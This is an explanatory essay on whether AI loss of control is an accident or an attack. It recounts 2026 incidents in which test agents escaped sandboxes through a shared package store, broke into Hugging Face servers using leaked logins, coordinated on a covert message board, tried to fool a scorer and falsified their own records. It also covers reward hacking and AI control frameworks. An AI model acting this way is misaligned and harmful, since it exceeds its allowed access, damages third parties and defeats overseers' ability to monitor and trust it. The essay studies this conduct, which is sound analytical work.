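# Loss of control over AI: accident, attack, or both

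## What loss of control, hazard and threat mean

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person telling them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue, and later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The break-in resembled an accident because neither company wanted it and no outsider was behind it, but it also resembled an attack because the agents pursued an aim and worked around obstacles.

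Researchers and officials call such events loss of control, meaning that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Whether this is a kind of accident or a kind of attack matters because societies deal with the two differently. For example, engineers use different methods to estimate the risk of a burst boiler and the risk of a burglary, and boiler inspectors work for a different body from the officers who track burglars.

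### Agents and what they pursue

An AI agent is an AI model that has a goal and tools, such as a browser or the means to run code, and that chooses its own steps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, uses nearly the same definition in its *Preliminary Report*. People use agents because they cannot, or do not want to, spell out every step. On the page for its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel writes of the Hugging Face break-in, "No human directed the individual steps". The same is true when an agent books the right flight, so the lack of human direction does not explain why the steps in the break-in went against the wishes of the people who set the task.

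Suppose a housing association gives an agent access to its email and repairs database, and tells it to bring the number of open repair requests below fifty by Friday. The staff expect it to chase plumbers and order parts. By Thursday only twelve requests are open, but most of the boilers still don't work, because the agent has marked requests as finished without getting the repairs done. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the literal measure of success in a way its designers did not want. Misalignment is the wider term for an AI system pursuing something its developer or operator did not intend, in this case a short list instead of working boilers. Adaptation is a change in behaviour in response to an obstacle, as when the association withdraws the agent's right to close requests and the agent starts merging them instead. The term does not imply that the agent understood why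 the obstacle was there.

An agent that sends the plumber to the wrong flat has also failed, but better software would probably fix the problem. The panel's brief, in a passage that appears in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes such ordinary failures from misalignment. Ordinary failures come from missing knowledge, a misread request or a random mistake, and greater competence reduces them. Greater competence can make misalignment worse, because the system becomes better at pursuing the wrong objective. For example, a more capable agent at the housing association might attach a plausible note from a plumber to every request it closed. *Did OpenAI's AI agents go 'rogue'?* (The Indian Express, 2026), which reports on the break-in, makes the usual distinction between a capability failure, in which the system cannot complete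 the task, and an alignment failure, in which it completes the task in a way that conflicts with what people expected.

Training can also give a model unintended goals, which are harder to spot than a badly worded target. Developers reward a model when it scores well on practice tasks, and the model may learn to collect the reward without doing the task (reward hacking) or to interfere with the process that gives the reward (reward tampering). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists both among the misaligned behaviours that training can produce. Its earlier *Preliminary Report* warned that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating. In laboratory settings, some systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

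### How much control people must lose

The panel's definition of loss of control, which it repeats in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concerns what people are able to do, and the word "reliably" is an important part of it. An operator who stops an agent once, late and partly by luck, has not shown reliable control. The panel drew that lesson from the break-in, concluding that halting it gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents. Control in this sense can fail in more than one place. The Indian Express, in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, distinguishes research on alignment, which aims to make a system pursue what its developers intend, from work on external control and security. Successful alignment would let people direct an agent, and external controls are meant to constrain or stop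 it if alignment fails.

Other definitions include the consequences. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, counts only situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences are "unintended and potentially catastrophic", so cold boilers would not qualify. The study's wording also bears on the question of accident or attack. "Unintended" suggests an accident, yet the recommendations concern the detection of "LOC threats" (LOC is short for loss of control).

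Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed degrees in place of a single line. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control in them, and judged 12 concrete enough to put a price on. They then ranked the 12 by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the course of the harm. The result is a scale with three bands:

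- Deviation covers events that do some harm and are relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers harm that is as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the border between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They started from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted that sum for inflation.

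The idea that loss of control comes in degrees is more useful than the numbers. Stix and colleagues had no separate estimates for severity and persistence, so they used the same dollar figure for both. Their chart therefore cannot show a harm that is small but unstoppable, or one that is vast but brief. The least costly of the 12 scenarios comes to about $30 billion, so none falls in the deviation band, where a break-in that ends within days most likely belongs.

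Definitions of loss of control differ most over whether control must be hard to regain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to two cases: an AI system that cheats to get a high score on a test, and a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Both arguably count as loss of control under the European definition, but neither meets the stricter one because people easily regained control. Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the stricter definition for a framework on emergency response, which it suits because the framework covers what to do once a system is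 already operating outside human control. The UN panel's definition is closer to the European one.

Some public disagreement about loss of control may result from this difference. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said at a Hindustan Times conference in November 2026 that significant loss of control events were already happening. The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for the upper house of the British Parliament, says experts disagree about when, if ever, "active loss of control" will become a significant risk. Russell and the experts who doubt the risk can both be right if he is using the looser threshold and they are using the stricter one.

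The term "loss of control" does not specify a cause. Stix and colleagues allow for two triggers, misalignment and what they call pure malfunctions, in which something breaks without the system pursuing an unintended goal. They also found that older industries use the phrase for both accidents and adversaries' actions. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path. In defence, it can mean that an enemy has gained control of a weapon, though it can also refer to mishaps in air combat. In their view, no other sector has meaningfully dealt with a system that itself causes the loss of control, as AI may do.

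Loss of control can also happen slowly. The Hindustan Times contrasts sudden events, such as an agent escaping a test environment, with a gradual build-up as performance drifts and human monitoring weakens. At the housing association, staff might check every closed request in the first month, one in ten by the third, and none by winter, when nobody remembers how to run the repairs desk by hand, and no single day would mark the loss. Stix and colleagues leave the broader possibility of human disempowerment out of their scale because it is too uncertain to quantify. The dispute over whether a loss of control is an accident or an attack arises mainly with sudden losses, since an agent doesn't need to work around a check that people have stopped making.

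### Safety, security and the two tests

Engineers have long distinguished safety from security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two differences between them. The first is intent. Safety work deals largely with harm that nobody intends, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, while security work assumes an opponent who means to cause harm. The second is the direction of the danger, since safety protects the surroundings from the system, while security protects the system from hostile outsiders.

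For most machines the two tests agree. A brake failure is unintended and endangers the street, so it is a safety problem by both tests. Qi and colleagues describe cases that are harder to classify. When users trick a chatbot past its guardrails and obtain instructions for a bomb, critics often reply that the instructions are too naive to be useful in practice. If so, the surroundings are in little danger, and a safety engineer might disregard the case. A security engineer would still record a failure, because somebody has defeated a protective part of the system. Intent can also be unclear, since people sometimes send a chatbot hostile messages out of curiosity or for fun. Qi and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed publicly in 2016.

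An agent that breaks out of a test is hard to classify by either intent or the direction of the harm. No person intends the harm, yet the agent's steps serve an aim. The direction depends on whose system is considered. In July 2026, OpenAI's system endangered its surroundings, while Hugging Face had to defend its own system against something from outside.

The two traditions have separate words for the source of harm. A hazard is a possible source of harm that nobody is using to cause harm, such as an icy road or a corroded tank. A threat is a possible source of harm that has a goal and the capability to pursue it against a defender. An adversary is an actor that chooses its actions to defeat the defender's measures. A thief who tries every car door in a street is a threat, and is also an adversary if he learns when the guard goes off shift and comes then. "Accident" describes the outcome,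 an unplanned and unwanted loss, and someone may still be to blame for it, such as a driver who was texting. Official usage is sometimes looser. The 2011 Homeland Security assessment counted adversarial, human-caused events among its hazards.

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, names three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system: it has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings leave it room to do so. These resemble the intent, capability and opportunity by which security analysts commonly judge an opponent. They also resemble the fuel, heat and oxygen that a fire needs. Removing any one of these stops a fire, whether or not someone started it deliberately. Bengio's conditions describe how the harm comes about and are compatible with treating loss of control as either a threat or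 a hazard.

### Where the two aims collide

A measure that serves safety often serves security as well, but not always. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises a system can cause it to harm the people around it, so safety often requires security.

Safety and security can conflict, as a fire door shows. Anyone inside must be able to open it at once, in the dark and without a key, or they may die in a fire. But a door that opens easily can also let burglars in or stolen goods out, so for security it should stay locked. Builders ease the conflict with a bar that opens the door only from the inside. This works when the people inside are the ones who need protection and the burglar is outside. It doesn't work in a prison, where the people who must be able to escape a fire are the people the door is meant to hold. Containing an AI agent is more like the prison case, because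 the agent is already inside and working.

### Two kinds of institution

A safety regulator licenses, inspects and investigates. In aviation, officials approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers, check airlines' maintenance, and look for the causes of a crash so that other airlines can avoid them. A security agency collects intelligence about opponents and their plans, helps likely targets protect themselves, and responds to attacks, for example by working to expel an intruder.

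Research funding also reflects the split between safety and security. Qi and colleagues note that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries, while DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a separate programme on defending AI against deception. The split has gone furthest in nuclear energy, where states negotiated safety and security separately, and information sharing, legal frameworks and policies then developed differently in the two fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more recently suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more closely.

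## The 2026 cases in which AI agents broke into outside systems

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented of the 2026 cases, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators have all published accounts of it. OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, wrote the METR report. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on the events of 7 to 13 July.

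### The test and the intended isolation

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI system can break into software. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in succeeded. The agents were told to use only that flaw and that any other route would count as a failure. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work.

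About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but lacked its usual safeguards in these tests.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed computer environment with no direct route to the internet. But OpenAI supplied the ordinary software packages the agents needed through an internal store that many sandboxes shared. Agents could leave messages for each other in the store, and it turned out to have a route to the internet.

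### Warnings from May to July

Agents had been misusing the store for two months. On 8 May, during training, one of them had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through the store. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking whether anyone had a missing file, and from the next day other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time a team at OpenAI saw the notes and the forbidden access.

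A month later, agents working on ExploitGym tasks gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test and to the improvised message board, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents' traffic then grew so heavy that the store failed on 4 July. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the routes it had found and wiped the messages by starting a fresh copy. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

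Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these signs. OpenAI explains that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the agents' communication was. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

### The break-in of 11 to 13 July

The new runs launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible began leaving messages in the store by a different method. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using this new board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had put over 70,000 messages and files on it.

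Agents got past OpenAI's network controls again and reached the public internet. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face login details that users had exposed online and posted them for the other agents. Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

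About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to that timeline, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names suggest a connection with the tests.

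At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running simultaneously, including all eleven that METR had identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended them but does not know which. The attack had already faded when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts. It expelled the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the matter to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly attributed the intrusion to a system of autonomous agents, but the company did not know whose they were. The disclosure suggested that they ran on either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable model without restrictions.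 Both guesses would fit an ordinary criminal using AI as a tool, and the disclosure refers throughout to an attacker.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer checking on its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity inside its own research systems, which agents were by then attacking too. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins because of the break-in, and OpenAI announced the connection the next day. By then a week had passed since the lock-out, and for most of that time neither company had known that the attack came from a test.

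The activity on 19 July involved more than one model. Agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator control. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and on 25 July halted all use of the research model that had led the attack.

### What the agents were after

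The accounts disagree about the purpose of the break-in. OpenAI describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and Hugging Face also concluded that they were trying to steal the answers. METR found that most of the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

Many of the agents did not need the answers. Within hours of the board's creation, some had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without carrying out the required break-in. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and took it to mean that the scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify a flag obtained by the wrong route. They therefore looked for ways to make a false success look genuine, with Hugging Face's servers as a possible source of clues. OpenAI was not running that check, and according to METR, an agent could have passed by submitting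 the flag it already had.

METR's evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so most had both. The scorer was the main motive for roughly 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did much of the reading, and METR warns that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free computing credits worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text.

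Studying a scorer in order to fool it is closer to what an adversary does than stealing answers is, because the agent is trying to defeat a check rather than take a shortcut. In this case, the agents inferred from a research paper that there was such a check, but there wasn't one.

The two reports also differ on whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI writes that the group "successfully completed its objectives". METR reports that, up to 13 July, the agents never found a general way past the scorer. OpenAI's phrase is accurate for the entry into Hugging Face, but the agents entered only as a means of getting past the scorer.

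### What points to an accident at Hugging Face

Nobody intended the tasks to be impossible, but 198 of the 898 in OpenAI's tests, about 22%, have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym puts the share of impossible tasks higher, at 30% to 40%. On either figure, the agents that looked for another way to succeed were mostly those that had no legitimate one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

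Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a weakness in the set-up, copied the original and received full credit. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no control for this, so the agent took over the machine, changed the time from there and was also rewarded. When OpenAI later reviewed the training records, it found that this kind of cheating and probing had increased as training went on. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and it thinks the habit spread to unapproved channels such as the message board.

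Some of the causes lay in OpenAI's test setup. The sandboxes shared a store that did not separate users, the filters were off, and testing resumed the day after the repairs. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and surrounding software that its products use, and found that the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. These are the company's own preliminary experiments, but they suggest that the same model behaves very differently depending on its surroundings.

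The agents also did less damage than they could have. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. METR describes one agent that decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen access. Another agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher about a private dataset, but dropped the idea after a different agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

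### What points to an adversary at Hugging Face

When OpenAI or Hugging Face blocked the agents, the agents looked for other routes, which does not happen in an accident such as a burst pipe. OpenAI closed the known routes on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July agents had found a new way to leave messages and a new way to reach the internet. When Hugging Face's defences rejected their connections as automated traffic, they looked for connections that would appear more ordinary.

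They also divided the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and others passed the work on. METR estimates that this agent's assignments made up about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and closer to a fifth at first, on 9 July. The agents developed rules for claiming a task, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan, though these had limits. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none replied. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the rest. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

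Many of the agents also recognized that they were breaking the rules. METR's later reading of their reasoning contradicts an early Fortune article, which suggested that the AI had not known it was hacking and might not have regarded the work as cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR found one agent that refused to take part. In about 1,300 records, between three and six agents considered telling a human, but none did. This evidence is limited because the text a model writes while working may not fully explain its behavior.

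How much the agents concealed is less certain than the other facts. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified parts of it. METR saw only small, obvious attempts, but notes that skilful falsification would be hard to detect. Nearly all of this was aimed at the automatic scorer. The agents often reasoned about getting past both companies' automatic security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. In the clearest cases of deception, agents sent changes to Hugging Face with harmless-looking descriptions.

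OpenAI states that none of the falsification it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found altered entries in the records OpenAI supplied. Both can be true if the monitors use a separate log, but neither report establishes whether they do. The answer matters to anyone who plans to investigate a future incident from the agents' own records.

### Anthropic, Meta, Google and the Medicare portal

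Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced on 30 July that its models had also broken into three real organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. In September, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

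The first three cases resemble accidents in that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. An agent told to attack a practice target may hit a real one while following its instructions exactly, if the people running the test have left real systems exposed. The cases also resemble attacks by an adversary, because the models broke into organisations that had not agreed to be targets, and malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The harm to those organisations was the same whether or not the model had any indication that they were real. That indication matters most for classifying the cases, however, because a model that continued after recognising a real target would look much more like the agents at Hugging Face.

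Meta and Google have made similar disclosures, and OpenAI reported another case, involving copied emails, on 18 November. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents. These include not only break-ins but also cases in which agents faked results or acted against their users' intentions. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. One badly arranged test at OpenAI therefore cannot explain all of these events. Developers may still be making the same mistakes, such as rewarding any result that passes an automatic check.

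An incident involving a portal for Medicare, a public health insurance programme, dates from 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The government heard of it on 10 September, twelve weeks later, and an Australian inquiry is examining the case. The dates alone do not show whether the delay arose because nobody noticed an accident, because an intrusion was hard to detect, or because someone knew and did not pass the news on.

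### What the test figures measure

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, carried out 122 runs in which agents had live internet access and some safeguards were off. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, all of them in 10 of the runs. These cases resemble accidents in that the testers chose to open the connection and remove the safeguards. They resemble attacks in that the agents took steps nobody had sanctioned, more than once in at least one run. It is unclear from the count whether the agent in that run was persisting against an obstacle or repeating a mistake.

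Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give nearly 16%, but that would count some runs more than once. If the runs were independent, this result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%. The uncertainty is larger when runs are not independent, as in the case of the message board at OpenAI.

The institute ran its test without the usual protections, so its 8% figure does not measure how often ordinary AI products misbehave. Products normally have their safeguards on, and most people use them for help with things like letters and spreadsheets. The test shows what can happen when protections are missing, much as a crash test shows what happens to a car that hits a wall but not how often cars crash. OpenAI's hundredfold difference between test and product conditions is a further reason for caution, but it comes from another test, so the British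 figure should not simply be divided by a hundred.

One laboratory reportedly had six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500 (0.004%). That rate is almost two thousand times lower than the rate in the British test, but the two figures measure different things. The British figure is the share of runs in a small test with live internet access. The laboratory's figure depends on what its evaluations were, how many of them gave an agent any chance to reach an outside system, and what counted as one incident. For example, the attack on Hugging Face, which involved 700 agents, could be counted as one incident or as 700.

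The count also depends on how thoroughly a laboratory looks. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and again in June but did not treat it as a serious incident, and the company discovered how common the behaviour had been in training only when it reviewed the records after July. A count made at OpenAI on 1 July would have left most of this out. Six in 141,006 is therefore better read as the number of incidents the laboratory found and chose to count than as the chance that an evaluation goes wrong.

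## Whether a misaligned AI is a hazard or a threat

Two papers from 2025 differ on whether misalignment is a safety problem or a security problem. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) count misaligned objectives as a safety problem, alongside software bugs and specification errors, because no malicious actor is involved. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind treat misalignment as closer to an attack in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match skilled people across a wide range of mental work. Their chart of the main risks gives the key driver of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary".

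Lin and colleagues sort risks into safety and security by intent. They say a security problem needs something worth protecting, a weakness in it, and an adversary who means to exploit that weakness. Their examples of adversaries are hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored groups and malicious insiders, all of them people. They class an AI system that pursues the wrong objective as a safety problem, even if it has superhuman abilities and does irreversible damage. They write that the "adversary" in safety work is often complexity, uncertainty or an incomplete understanding of how the system behaves.

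Shah and colleagues group risks by the measures that would reduce them, so they distinguish mistakes from misalignment by what the system knows. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. In misalignment, the system does something it knows its developer did not intend. The same agent would be misaligned if it knew that the line needed maintenance and that the operators would object, but overloaded it anyway.

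Both papers attribute the mistake to complexity, but they disagree about how to classify an agent that knows it should not cause the blackout. Lin and colleagues would still call this case a safety problem, since no person wants the blackout.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "know", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. In their usage, a system causes harm knowingly if the harm has an "intrinsic reason", a factor present in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict. The factor counts even if the system cannot put it into words, as long as researchers could detect it in the system's internal activity. By this definition, a lending model that turns down applicants because they belong to a minority group is misaligned, whereas a chatbot that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake, because nobody told it where the user was.

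The lending model has a serious fault, but it is a poor example of an adversary because it does nothing to keep its bias when the lender corrects it. Shah and colleagues also describe a better example, a system that writes code and earns a reward whenever its changes go into use. It learns to get changes into use rather than to write good code. Once the developers give it more permissions and less oversight, it finds a way to release changes that nobody has reviewed. Shah and colleagues say it is in "an adversarial relationship with overseers". Their category of misalignment includes both systems, but the safety label that Lin and colleagues prefer suits the lending model much better than the coding system.

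An analogy from Lin and colleagues suggests why. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, along with a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the calculation to see whether the message arrived intact. This catches random noise but not Eve, who alters the message on the way and computes a new checksum to match. Against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

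The checksum fails against Eve because she can recompute it after altering the message, and it would fail even if she meant to be kind. Lin and colleagues instead distinguish Eve from the noise by her intent. The checksum would also fail against a misaligned agent that changed a record and then updated the checksum, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in did falsify records of their own work. A defender who looked only for a malicious person would have found none and therefore chosen the checksum.

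### The argument that it is a hazard

One argument for treating misalignment as a hazard is that the harmful behaviour comes from the system's training, instructions and setting, not from an outside actor who wants the harm. On this view, the remedy is better design. This way of thinking has a long history in AI research. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Amodei, Olah and colleagues used the word "accidents" in 2016 for cases in which a designer has an objective in mind but the system produces "harmful and unexpected results". The causes they proposed included reward hacking, limited human oversight, and differences between training and the conditions of later use.

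The 1983 film *WarGames* illustrates the argument. A teenager connects to a military computer, mistakes it for one belonging to a games company, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer plays to win, and because it has access to real missiles, it almost starts a real war. On this argument, the computer is still pursuing its original goal and hasn't gone rogue, and the fault lies with the people who gave a game-playing computer access to missiles.

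Some experts have explained the 2026 break-ins in the same way. In The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, Karthik Vaidhyanathan, who teaches at IIIT-Hyderabad, imagines an agent told to cut a company's computing costs. If nobody has restricted its permissions, it might decide to shut systems down. He would attribute this to the agent not understanding limits that people thought were obvious, rather than to rebellion. K. Ramarao Kanneganti of Aganitha AI adds that the crucial distinction is between giving an agent information and giving it authority. For instance, an AI system that can only draft an email can do less harm than one that can also send it.

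Security has always dealt with insiders as well as outsiders, so the harm at Hugging Face could be a security problem even though no outsider wanted it. Banks watch their own cashiers, and Lin and colleagues include malicious insiders among the adversaries. They could reply that a dishonest cashier is a person who means to steal, but that assumes only people can be adversaries, which is the point in dispute. In other cases an outsider does want the harm, as when someone uses prompt injection to redirect an agent, and Lin and colleagues count those as security problems.

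A misaligned AI's behaviour does come from its training, instructions and setting, but this description covers cases that need very different handling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In another experiment, feedback on AI systems' answers made the systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

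Training explains both results, but the failure in the coin game is easier to deal with. The designers can see it at once and can probably fix it by moving the coin around during training. The evaluators in the other experiment have a harder problem, because the training has made their own judgement less reliable. Even when people know that training caused a behaviour, they still have to work out what the system will do next and how to respond.

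Better design is often the right remedy. OpenAI's later experiments support this, because its agents attacked outside infrastructure far less often when they worked under the instructions and software that its products use. But some designs, such as locks, have to be tested against somebody who is trying to defeat them, while others, such as boilers, do not.

Shah and colleagues advise caution about training an AI system on the alerts of the monitor that watches it, because the system may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it. Metal fatigue in a boiler does not adapt to inspection in this way. The difference is a reason to test AI systems as a locksmith tests a lock, by considering how someone would try to defeat it.

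*WarGames* supports both sides of the dispute. Late in the film, the computer starts searching for the missile launch code by itself, and the staff cannot get in to stop it. It keeps going because its goal has not changed. For the people in the control room, it hardly matters whether "rogue" is the right word, because the system is working against them. Yet they save the world without defeating it, by getting it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner and gives up the war.

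### The argument that it is a threat

The opposing argument is that a misaligned system may have the capability and opportunity to cause harm, along with something that works like intent. It also responds to defences, so defenders must plan for its choices as they would for a burglar's.

Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system whose behaviour could be disastrous for much of humanity. This definition leaves out motive, so it avoids the objection that only humans go rogue. But it does not separate threats from hazards, since a system that might cause a catastrophe by mistake would also qualify.

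The break-in at Hugging Face demonstrated capability and opportunity. Intent is harder to establish, and experts disagree about it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes comments on the risk that AI will pursue its own goals in conflict with human ones. One expert attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Another argued that even a system that only simulates language could take harmful actions no human intended, and counted this as "pursuing a goal".

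These two experts need not disagree about any event, because one describes where a goal comes from and the other describes what a system does with it. Similarly, a soldier's objective comes from his commanders, but the other side still has to prepare for him to pursue it.

There is good evidence that agents can respond to defences. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) quotes a UK AI Security Institute incident report about an agent that tried to add harmful code to a public software project. When somebody publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

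This agent responded to what people had noticed about it, which is close to how an adversary behaves. Getting around an obstacle proves little by itself, since flood water also gets around walls. The case involved one agent in a test, so it shows that such behaviour is possible but gives little idea of how common it is.

Shah and colleagues put the argument into practice by treating an AI model like an insider the company does not trust. They would restrict what it can reach, watch for unusual activity, and keep and audit its logs. To check these measures, testers instruct or retrain the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for real damage and see how far it gets. An advantage of this method is that nobody needs to decide whether the model is hostile, because the testers make it act as if it were.

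They also expect defences that can stop an adversary to prevent harm from mistakes. If so, a cautious developer loses little by treating the system as an adversary. This is reasonable for the system's own mistakes, since a defence that blocks a harmful action can block it whether or not the system intends harm. It does not extend to mistakes by the people who build the defences, such as the misconfigured tests that led to the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

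The comparison with a burglar is also weak because a developer has far more influence over what its agents pursue than a bank has over what burglars want. A company that thought only about containment might keep strengthening its security without asking why so many of its agents had tasks that no model had ever solved.

### Whether the goals are in the machine or the observer

Critics say the threat argument anthropomorphizes AI, meaning that it attributes human traits to something that lacks them. In the Techdirt article, Glyn Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures important issues. His article also describes agents that impersonated a website's administrator and formed teams, and such behavior is hard to report without suggesting a purpose.

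The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way to use such words without first settling what a machine is like inside. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it means treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, because for some systems this gives the most effective predictions and explanations. Dennett applied it to people, animals, machines and hypothetical aliens. For example, somebody playing chess against a computer cannot follow its calculations, but can expect it to take an undefended queen because it "wants" to win. The same language does not improve predictions about a thermostat, because the rule that it switches on below 18 degrees already predicts everything it does.

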